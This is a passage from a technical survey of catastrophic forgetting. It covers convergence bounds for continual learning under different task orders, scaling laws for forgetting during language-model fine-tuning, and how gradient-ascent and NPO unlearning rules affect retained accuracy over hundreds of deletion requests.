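where $\theta$ runs over the nonzero angles between the tasks. The factor $1-\cos^2\theta$ is small when the tasks are nearly aligned, because fitting one then almost fits the other. The factor $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$ shrinks slowly for the same tasks, because each refit barely moves the weights towards the joint solution. After two updates the worst angle is 45° and the limit is 0.125. After 20 updates the worst angle is 13° and the limit is 0.009, and after 200 they are 4° and 0.0009. Nearly aligned tasks can take arbitrarily long to reach the joint solution, but the model makes only small errors on the way.

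### Orders in which forgetting does not fade

Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic only if its worst case does not approach zero as the number of updates grows. This definition is stricter than the usual one, but some task orders meet it.

Gradual change between tasks can do far more damage than abrupt change, as an example with two weights shows. The solutions of each one-example task form a line, and all the lines pass through $w^*$. Suppose the weights start on the first task's line at distance 1 from $w^*$, and each later line is turned 0.9° from the one before, always in the same direction. Training on each task projects the weights onto its line, which multiplies their distance from $w^*$ by the cosine of 0.9°, or about 0.99988. After 100 projections the distance is still 0.988, but the weights now lie at right angles to the first line, as seen from $w^*$, and the squared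 error on the first task is 0.976, close to its maximum of 1. If training had gone straight from the first task to the last, a single projection would have moved the weights to $w^*$, which solves both tasks.

The full construction places most tasks close to the first one and nearly at right angles to the last, so the model forgets almost all of them. As the number of tasks $k$ grows, forgetting approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$.

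Repeating the tasks in a cycle prevents this. If the model still makes an error on an old task when the task comes round again, training corrects it, and the correction brings the weights closer to $w^*$. The starting distance is finite, so the corrections have to shrink. For $T\ge3$ tasks that have gone through more than $T$ cycles, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting satisfies

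$$\frac{T^2}{24ek}\;\le\;\sup F(k)\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt k},\ \frac{T^2(d-r_{\max})}{2k}\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ the largest number of independent inputs in any task. Kong and colleagues later proved a bound of order $T^3/k$, which does not depend on the number of weights. These guarantees take a long time to become useful. With ten tasks, $T^2/\sqrt k$ drops below 1, the most that forgetting can ever be, only after 10,000 updates, or 1,000 full cycles.

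The error on a real collection of tasks can be much lower than the worst case. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) analysed cycles of tasks with one example each, which amount to a 1937 method for solving linear equations one at a time. They found the exact worst-case error for any given set of inputs and order, and simpler bounds based on how much the inputs overlap. One cycle solves every task if the inputs are all at right angles to each other or all parallel. For the two inputs above, their bound guarantees that each cycle removes at least 53% of the squared distance to the joint solution, and each cycle actually removes 87% once the alternation is under way.

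### Random orders and the search for the best rate

Suppose each update uses a task picked at random from a fixed pool. Each correction reduces the model's squared distance to $w^*$, and the correction's expected size depends on the model's average error over the pool. If the model made large errors for many updates, the corrections would reduce the squared distance by more than its starting value, which is impossible. The average error over $k$ updates therefore falls at least as fast as $1/k$.

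Forgetting was hardest to bound for the final model, which is the one people use. In principle, that model could be much worse than the average of the models before it. Evron and colleagues' original bound on its expected forgetting was $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights, $k$ is the number of updates, and $\bar r$ is the average number of independent inputs per task. For a model with a million weights and small tasks, this bound is uninformative until about nine million updates.

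Evron, Levinstein and colleagues removed the dependence on model size in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), with a bound of order $k^{-1/4}$. They also proved a bound of order $T^{-1/4}$ for a single pass through $T$ tasks in random order, so a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting even if no task is repeated. Attia and colleagues improved the rate to $k^{-1/2}$. Dereziński and Dong then reached $k^{-3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) and found that their technique could barely improve on that rate.

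Two months later, Dereziński and Dong proved a rate of $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). No better rate holds for every collection of tasks, because two suitably chosen tasks can cause forgetting of that order. The language model Gemini proposed the crucial inequality but supported it with a theorem that does not exist. Dereziński and Dong passed the idea to ChatGPT, which proved the inequality.

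The proof compares a sequence of $k$ random updates with one of $k+1$. Deleting any update from the longer sequence leaves $k$ independent random updates, so the expected difference between the two sequences equals the average effect of a deletion. The proof shows that the effects of all $k+1$ possible deletions add up to no more than a fixed constant, however long the sequence, so the average effect is at most that constant divided by $k+1$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the difference in squared distance between the sequences is the expected size of the next correction, which measures the current model's error.

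The table shows how much the improvements matter. It ignores constant factors and assumes a model with a million weights and small tasks.

| Result | Bound on forgetting | Updates needed to bring the bound to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | $d/k$ | 100,000,000 |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | $k^{-1/4}$ | 100,000,000 |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | $k^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | $k^{-3/4}$ | about 460 |
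| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | $1/k$ | 100 |

In October, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave an arguably simpler proof with an explicit constant. It measures forgetting as half the squared distance from the final weights to each earlier task's solution space. Expected forgetting is then at most $10D^2/k$, where $D$ is the starting distance to a joint solution. For linear classification with a weak penalty on weight changes, the bound is $129D^2\log^2(ek)/k$, which shrinks only slightly more slowly.

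A bound on the loss also limits how many earlier tasks the model can get wrong. Suppose each task is one example with an input of length 1 and a target of 0 or 1, and the model rounds its prediction to the nearer target. Its answer can then be wrong only if the prediction is off by at least 0.5. The $10D^2/k$ bound therefore implies that the expected share of wrong answers on earlier tasks is at most $80D^2/k$. With $D=1$, this limit is 8% after 1,000 updates and 0.8% after 10,000.

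Schliserman and Koren's proof also shows that, in this setting, the expected squared drift over the next $n$ updates is at most $2n$ times the expected squared length of the next update. Random order therefore keeps drift close to or below $\delta\sqrt n$, the drift expected from updates in unrelated directions, even if the tasks overlap heavily.

However, the $1/k$ rate assumes that the distance $D$ to a joint solution is fixed, and $D$ may grow as new requests arrive. If every request adds an independent fact that needs its own change in the weights, $D^2$ grows in proportion to $k$, so the bound $10D^2/k$ stays constant. The theorem then no longer guarantees that forgetting will fade, although the model may not actually forget. For example, it forgets nothing if the inputs are all at right angles to each other.

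### Can a better order be chosen?

Training on tasks in a repeating cycle can work better than picking them at random. If 100 one-example tasks have inputs at right angles, a cycle solves them all in 100 updates, while random picks take about 519 updates on average to reach every task once. Yu and Diakonikolas's bounds explain this advantage for weakly overlapping inputs. But random order did better in a demonstration by Evron and colleagues with 128 tasks and only two weights, where the inputs inevitably overlapped heavily.

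Each update reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by the square of the update's length, so a greedy rule is to always choose the task that requires the largest update. Tsipory and colleagues tested this rule on 50 regression tasks with random data and 50 image-classification tasks. For the images, they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than random ones in the regression tests and gave better accuracy on the images. A related rule, which picks the task with the highest current loss, did about as well. Choosing very different tasks one after another therefore seems to help, which fits the example of the slowly turning lines.

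A greedy order can fail on tasks where a random order cannot. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of $d-1$ tasks, where $d$ is the number of weights, on which a single greedy pass ends with an average loss of at least $\tfrac18-\tfrac1{4d}$, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With 1,000 weights, that is about 0.125, and adding more weights and tasks does not lower it. The greedy rule selects the most dissimilar tasks early, and the loss can then rise slowly over the remaining tasks. If tasks may repeat, this failure does not occur, and the loss falls at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$. Another solution is to start greedily and switch to random order once the updates become small, which keeps the guarantee for random orders.

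The guarantees for random order do not cover update requests handled strictly as they arrive. People ask for corrections and deletions when they need them, and several requests on the same subject may well arrive in a row. A developer who can wait could instead collect requests and shuffle them.

### When no weights fit every request

All these guarantees assume that one set of weights fits every task. This is plausible for a model with many more weights than examples, provided the tasks are consistent. Evron and colleagues (2025) note that the assumption excludes tasks that contradict one another, for which forgetting the earlier task may even be desirable.

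Suppose one edit requires the answer 1 for the input $(1,0)$ and a later edit requires 0 for the same input. However often training alternates between them, applying one always leaves an error of 1 on the other. If the later edit is a correction, this is harmless, and the old answer should leave the retained set. Indirect contradictions are harder to handle. An edit may change a company's location to Paris while the retained set still lists it as paying German taxes. A large network may have enough capacity to give both answers, so the assumption fails only if the answers depend on the same weights in a way that training cannot separate.

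Deletion can create a contradiction even when the original data contained none. Suppose the retained set consists of the input $(1,0)$ with target 1 and the input $(0,1)$ with target 0. Fitting both requires weights of $(1,0)$, so the model predicts 0.6 for the input $(0.6,0.8)$. If someone then asks to delete an example with that input, the unlearning method tries to push its prediction to 0. The nearest weights that do so are $(0.64,-0.48)$, which cause errors of 0.36 and 0.48 on the retained examples. Retraining on the retained set removes both errors but returns the prediction for the deleted example to 0.6. Every further round of unlearning and retraining repeats this cycle.

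The contradiction comes from the target of 0. A model retrained without the deleted example would also predict 0.6, much as the retrained image classifier still recognised most of its deleted images, so matching the retrained model requires no change. Methods that push the model to fail on deleted data can set targets that no weights can meet while also fitting the retained set.

Schliserman and Koren analyze the case in which no weights fit every task. Their bound on the excess loss has two parts. One still shrinks roughly as $1/k$. The other depends on how strongly individual tasks pull on the weights at the best compromise between them, and it does not shrink if the step size is fixed. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that the loss persists, but the loss does persist in both examples above. Setting the step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$ makes the excess over the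 best compromise fall at about that rate, but then no single request takes full effect when it arrives. The same is true if a penalty on weight changes grows stronger as tasks accumulate.

### Deep networks

A deep network can keep forgetting even when some choice of weights would fit every task. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, which include many standard networks without bias terms. With a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights, learning a task amounts to moving to the nearest weights that fit it. For a linear classifier, the weights that fit a task form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. For deep networks, these sets can be curved or in separate pieces, and repeatedly moving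 to the nearest point in each task's set can get stuck before reaching weights that fit every task.

Their counterexample has two tasks and four weights. The model computes

$$f(x)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2$$

and has to give at least 1 for each of two inputs, which are approximately $(\tfrac19,1)$ and $(\tfrac19,-1)$. The two inputs demand opposite signs for the coefficient of $x_2$, so a joint solution has to rely on $x_1$, with a coefficient of about 9. Training starts from zero. The smallest change that fits the first input adjusts only $u_2$ and $v_2$, because $x_2$ is nine times as large as $x_1$. The smallest change that fits the second input reverses the sign of their coefficient. The weights $u_1$ and $v_1$ stay at zero forever. However many times the tasks alternate, the model falls at least 1.5 short of the required output on one of them. A linear classifier would converge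 to a joint solution on the same two inputs.

The failure occurs for a range of inputs and in any task order, and similar examples exist for other starting weights. But these examples do not show that large networks usually get stuck this way.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that if a smooth network starts training close enough to a joint solution, repeated passes over the tasks bring its weights to one exponentially fast, in either cyclic or random order. They conjecture that large pretrained models may start that close, since such models often do fairly well on a new task before any training on it. The condition becomes harder to meet as tasks accumulate. With the other quantities in the theorem held fixed, the maximum starting distance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of tasks, so training on 100 tasks has to start about 120 times closer than training on 10.

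The exponential rate also depends on tasks being repeated. With $M$ tasks in random order, the exponent is proportional to $k/M$, where $k$ is the number of updates. After $M$ updates, the guaranteed reduction is therefore the same factor whether $M$ is 10 or 10,000.

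## What governs forgetting when language models are fine-tuned

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to teach a subject, a language or a way of answering. The model usually loses some general ability in the process. How much it loses depends on how long fine-tuning lasts, how many weights it changes and how large each training step is. It also depends on the model's size, the length of its pretraining and how different the new data are from the old.

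### Update steps and trained weights

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fitted a formula to the first two of these quantities. The experiments used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Llama 2 7B chat, an open model with 7 billion weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices to each original weight matrix. The width they share, called the rank, determines the number of trained weights, which ranged from about 20 million at rank 8 to about 640 million at rank 256. Each model trained for 260 steps, either on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or on 100 news articles more recent than the model.

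The measure of forgetting was how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token predictions on Wikipedia text. It starts above zero because the original model is not certain of its own predictions. With $P$ trained weights and $N$ steps, the fitted law has the form

$$F(P,N)=F_\infty-c\left[\left(\frac aP\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac bN\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

For OpenOrca, the formula's parameters are $F_\infty\approx0.986$, $c\approx0.0035$, $a\approx388{,}000$, $b\approx23.6$, $\alpha\approx0.035$, $\beta\approx0.147$ and $\rho\approx7.69$. With 20 million trained weights, the formula gives forgetting of 0.80 after 100 steps and 0.86 after 200. With 32 times as many trained weights, it gives 0.91 after 200 steps. Doubling the steps therefore increases forgetting about as much as training 32 times as many weights.

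According to the formula, forgetting also levels off, because it can never exceed $F_\infty$. But that ceiling is extrapolated from 260 steps, so it is weak evidence of how much a model would forget over thousands of steps.

Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, whatever the rank. On OpenOrca, forgetting rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in that loss. If that held generally, stopping early or training fewer weights would not reduce forgetting at a given loss on the new data. But the line fit poorly outside the original experiments. Across other methods, such as training only the top three layers or all the weights, it explained 19% of the variation in forgetting, while the formula with $P$ and $N$ explained 87%.

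Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the size of the model as well. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned all the weights on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Some runs mixed in old data. Without it, their law for the rise in loss on pretraining text is

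$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}=A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{S^{\alpha}}+E$$

where $D$ is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, $S$ is the number of weights in the model, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. The exponent $\beta$ ranges from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for a collection of old books, so ten times as much new data multiplies the first term by between 1.3 and 3. Bethune and colleagues always used the model with the best loss on held-out new text. A larger dataset delays that point, so part of the effect of $D$ comes from extra steps.

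This law sets no upper limit on forgetting, although forgetting grows more slowly than the amount of data. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.5% of the total loss. The error was 0.7% to 0.8% when Bethune and colleagues fitted the law to smaller models and datasets and used it to predict results for larger ones. These errors are small compared with the large losses in small models, but they matter more where the total rise is only a few percent.

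### Learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, showed that forgetting depends on the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in the gradient update, and not only on the loss on the new data. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights each on conversations with an assistant, then tested them on six sets of general questions. At the same training loss, models trained with larger steps scored lower on these questions.

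Their explanation is that larger steps are less efficient. Along a single update, the change in the model's internal states grew roughly in proportion to the step, but the new loss improved by less and less. Suppose a step of length $s$ changes the internal states by $s$ and lowers the new loss by $s-s^2/2$. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes 8 steps of length 0.5, with a total change of 4.0. With steps of length 0.1, it takes 32 steps and a total change of about 3.2. With steps of length 0.01, it takes about 300 steps and a total change of about 3.0, which is the limit as the steps get shorter.

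The same diminishing returns appeared in *Forgetting in Language Models*, where models with 6 million weights learned English and then trained on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Lowering the learning rate reduced how much English the models forgot, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of training steps with no further benefit. Replay removed most of the trade-off between training speed and retention.

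Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that does not hurt performance on the new task. But they compared models by their loss on the training examples, so their experiments do not show what that rate is.

### Model size and spare capacity

The first well-known result on model size wrongly suggested that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the fall in a score relative to its starting value, averaged over the five stages. On a general-knowledge exam, forgetting rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

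The exam has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended close to the guessing score, and the largest fell further because it had started higher, an explanation that Luo and colleagues also suggest. On reading comprehension, where the models stayed above chance, the largest model lost more points but a smaller share of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. It fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, losing 66% of that lead, while the smallest fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, losing 81%.

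Bethune and colleagues found much less forgetting in larger models. According to their fitted formula, fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of mathematics problems raises the loss on pretraining data by roughly 1.8 in the 41-million-parameter model and 0.2 in the 1.27-billion-parameter one. When fine-tuned on scientific papers, their smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

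Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so comparing them with smaller models mixes the effects of size and starting loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* separated the two by pretraining models of different sizes to the same loss. When those models learned the same new material equally well, the larger ones forgot less.

The proposed reason is spare capacity. Earlier estimates suggest that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so one with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The experiments trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight, or about 120 million tokens, and another on 17,000 per weight, or about 100 billion. Both then learned Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. The briefly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on more text had to trade some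 ability in one language for ability in the other, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between them.

With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target. In those cases no weights fit every request, which would happen more often if each new request added information that the model had to store.

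It is hard to tell how close today's large models are to that limit. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 260 tokens per weight, far fewer than the saturated small model. Some released models have reached 60,000 tokens per weight, though their data and design also differ. Most of the models in these experiments had at most 46 million weights, and nobody directly measured how much information they held.

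### Length of pretraining

Longer pretraining improves a model but can also make fine-tuning harm it more. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on conversations, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse than the other at following instructions and about 2% worse on some general tests. Its scores dropped to the level of a model pretrained on half as much text.

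They then pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the benefits of longer pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but past a certain point more pretraining made the final model worse. That point came earlier when the changes to the weights were larger.

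Choosing the best learning rate for each new task helped in some cases, but models fine-tuned on mathematics, code and two classification tasks were still worse at predicting ordinary web text after very long pretraining. Springer and colleagues did not see this effect in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The smaller model had 3,000 tokens per weight, so the result is consistent with a shortage of capacity but does not prove it.

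Rofin and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In simple gradient descent, steps of size $\eta$ remain stable only where the curvature is below about $2/\eta$. Smaller steps therefore let the model enter sharply curved regions that larger steps would keep it out of. In those regions, a given weight change can do more damage.

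SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, provides the clearest evidence that the pretraining learning rate affects later forgetting. Its developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. An estimate of curvature stayed flat until the rate fell and then rose steeply, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. An explanation based on gradual loss of capacity would not predict this jump. *Forgetting in Language Models* also found that models that reached the same loss with a higher pretraining rate forgot less afterwards.

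The learning rate at the end of pretraining cannot fully explain why models pretrained for longer forget more. All the small models in Springer and colleagues' experiments finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, and those pretrained for longer still forgot more. The models with longer pretraining also spent more steps at low learning rates, which might have contributed. Capacity and curvature could both matter, and testing this would require varying the token count and the learning-rate schedule separately.

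### Distance between old and new data

Fine-tuning on text that resembles the pretraining data causes less forgetting. Under the law fitted by Bethune and colleagues, training their smallest model on 30 million tokens of Wikipedia raises its loss on the old data by less than 0.2, about a tenth of the rise from mathematics problems. Mathematics can be less disruptive, however. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that Llama 2 7B forgot more after training on programming than on mathematics, and least after training on mathematical web pages made up largely of English sentences. This fits the finding by Han and colleagues that models forget old text more when its tokens are rare in the new data.

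Whether data count as distant also depends on the ability being measured. Kalajdzievski tested a model that refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it refused 24 if it had trained on news and only 16 if it had trained on OpenOrca. But training on news did more damage than OpenOrca to its performance on school science questions. OpenOrca contains many examples of reasoning, which helps with science questions, but also many examples of doing what the user asks. Fifty requests is a small sample, but the results show how a single score for general ability can miss a serious loss.

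### Does LoRA forget less?

Models fine-tuned with adapters still forget. Kalajdzievski observed forgetting at every rank, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports substantial losses on old tasks with ordinary LoRA. Researchers disagree about whether adapters cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of general questions. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% on those questions and the LoRA model, at rank 256, scored 61.7%. But the LoRA model had also learned less, solving 22.4% of the programming problems compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

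LoRA did better when the training data were programming questions with answers. At rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning on programming, at just under 50%, and forgot less. After training on mathematical web pages, the two methods scored almost the same on the general questions (61.6% and 61.3%), but LoRA solved far fewer mathematics problems (20.3% against 29.3%). Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less.

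*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new task equally well. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more, and its weight matrices acquired strong new directions unlike any in the original model.

*Forgetting in Language Models* reports a case in which LoRA both learned less and forgot more. The model was much smaller and had trained on about 146 tokens per weight before it moved on to mathematics. The two comparisons differ in almost every respect:

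| | Biderman and colleagues | *Forgetting in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 billion weights | 205 million weights |
| New data | Code or mathematics, 73 million to 20 billion tokens | Mathematics, 10 million tokens, repeated |
| Learning rate | Tuned separately for each method | $10^{-5}$ for every method |
| End of training | Set in advance | When loss on held-out new data began to rise |
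| Measure of forgetting | Accuracy on general questions | Loss on pretraining text |

The shared learning rate probably explains why LoRA learned less. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually worked best at rates between $5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$, or 5 to 50 times the rate in the small-model experiment. Why LoRA forgot more is harder to explain, since a low rate normally reduces forgetting. LoRA may have needed many more steps before it stopped improving, or the small model may have had too little capacity. Comparing the methods at equal loss on the new data, with a tuned rate for each, would help settle this.

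LoRA limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in, but it doesn't prevent those changes from disrupting old knowledge. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, so even a very low-rank change can cause a lot of forgetting. LoRA seems to reduce forgetting in many ordinary uses, especially on code, but not always.

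### Several tasks in a row

A model that forgets less can still be less accurate after a sequence of tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports five runs with BERT-base, a small language model for classifying text. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA had learned less to begin with, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

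*TRACE* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics, medicine and code, in that order. Full fine-tuning ended with an average score of 26.3, and LoRA with 21.6. Training all the weights on the three subjects together gave 29.2. Almost all of LoRA's shortfall came from one subject, but it is impossible to tell from the final scores whether the model forgot that subject or never learned it properly.

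The order and the gap vary with the model and the tasks. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports a final average of 54.0% after supervised fine-tuning on tasks in sequence and 62.9% after training on them together, while reinforcement learning on the same sequence caused almost no forgetting.

Scores after each task are more informative than a final average. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, BLOOMZ lost general ability gradually over the five tasks, while LLaMA-7B lost much of it on the first. LLaMA's score on the knowledge exam fell from 37.3% to 24.1% over the sequence. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. A first round of varied fine-tuning may therefore protect a model during later, narrower rounds. But scores that level off near 25% on this exam may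 only mean that the model is doing no better than guessing.

Some of the accuracy lost after training on one task can also return after training on the next. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in sequence and tested it on unrelated tasks after each. In several versions of the training, scores on the unrelated tasks fell sharply after the model was trained to count objects, then rebounded after it was trained to identify birds. The paper interprets this as knowledge becoming temporarily inaccessible. Training only selected parts of the network kept the unrelated scores almost flat throughout.

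By contrast, a toy model with 2 million weights in *Forgetting in Language Models* showed no such recovery. It learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned the later ones. Four or five tasks are too few to tell a lasting plateau from a pause in a longer decline, especially if one task can reverse the damage from another.

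## What repeated deletion requests do to retained accuracy

Learning a new task can damage a model's old skills as a side effect, but a deletion request calls for some damage on purpose. The update has to make the model worse on the forget set without affecting the retained set, even though the two sets usually look alike and depend on the same weights. Retained accuracy after a series of deletions depends heavily on the update rule.

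### The main update rules

The simplest rule, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It moves the weights up the slope of the loss on the forget set, $L_f$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

A language model's loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. This loss cannot go below zero, which gives ordinary training a natural end point, but it has no upper bound, so gradient ascent has no end point. The loss is 4.6 when the probability is 1%, 9.2 when it is 0.01% and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The model would almost never produce the token in any of these cases, but gradient ascent can keep raising the loss.

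Gradient ascent pushes harder against an unwanted token as the model forgets it. A language model computes a raw score for every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the unwanted token has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its score has size $1-p$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Because the gradient is still large once the model has forgotten the token, each further step can disturb weights that the retained answers depend on.

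A common remedy is to add a term for the retained set:

$$L(\theta)=-L_f(\theta)+\lambda\,L_r(\theta)$$

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard choices for $L_r$. One is the ordinary loss on retained examples, which trains the model on the right answers again. The other is the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on those examples. Neither gives the combined loss a lower bound. With $\lambda=1$, cutting the unwanted token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the first term by 4.6, enough to offset a hundredfold fall in the typical probability of the correct retained tokens.

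Random labelling replaces the deleted answers with random ones and trains the model on them as usual. This loss has a lower bound, but the target is a poor one. If the labels keep changing, the best the model can do is give every token the same probability, about 1 in 128,000 for Llama 3. A model retrained without the deleted text would still write grammatical sentences about the subject, and its retained answers would use many of the same common words.

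Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the current model with a reference copy from before the deletion. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to the whole unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the reference gives to it. The loss and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\left(1+r^\beta\right),\qquad \nabla L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

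where $y$ is the answer to question $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a factor that depends on $r$. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens and the probability of each falls to about a third of its original value. Then $r$ is about $10^{-10}$ and the factor is 0.18. If each token's probability falls to a tenth, $r$ is $10^{-20}$ and the factor is 0.02, so the update has almost stopped.

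This protects the model within one request, but damage can still build up over many. If each request uses the model left by the previous one as its reference, $r$ resets to 1 every time and the next deletion starts at full strength.

### Three hundred requests in a row

Xu and colleagues tested these rules on a longer series of deletions than earlier work, which typically stopped before ten. They had GPT-4o write 600 invented items: personal profiles, imitations of copyrighted papers and code, and texts such as rumours. They trained several open language models on all 600, then deleted 300 of the items one at a time.

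Their measure of retained performance is not raw accuracy. They combine three scores on questions about the retained items: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and accuracy in predicting each next token. The geometric mean of the three is $R$. They then compare $R$ with $R^*$, the same quantity for a model that never trained on the deleted items:

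$$U=\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{R}{R^*}-1\right|\right)$$

If $R^*$ is 0.6, models with $R=0.3$ and $R=0.9$ both get a score of 0.5. The geometric mean makes $R$ sensitive to one weak component. Component scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 combine to 0.4, so a large drop in probability can halve $R$ even if the model still predicts most tokens correctly. Xu and colleagues interpolated the intermediate values of $R^*$ instead of training a separate comparison model for every checkpoint, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

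The table shows $U$ after 60, 180 and 300 deletions for models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The last row is FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose.

| Update rule | Llama-3-8B: 60 | 180 | 300 | Qwen3-14B: 60 | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ascent + retained-set loss | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Ascent + KL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
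| Random labels | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| NPO + KL | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Gradient ascent made the Llama model unusable before the first checkpoint. At the end, the model scored 24% on a four-option general-knowledge exam, no better than guessing, and solved none of the school mathematics problems. It also scored zero for forgetting, because that score compares it with a properly retrained model, which still gets some of the deleted answers right.

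NPO's final score of 0.09 was almost as bad, but the model kept much more of its ability on the exam and the mathematics. It scored 58% and 51% on them, compared with 66% and 59% for the comparison model. Most of the loss seems to have been on the invented items it had learned just before the deletions began. A score on recently learned data can therefore overstate how much a deletion method harms the model as a whole.

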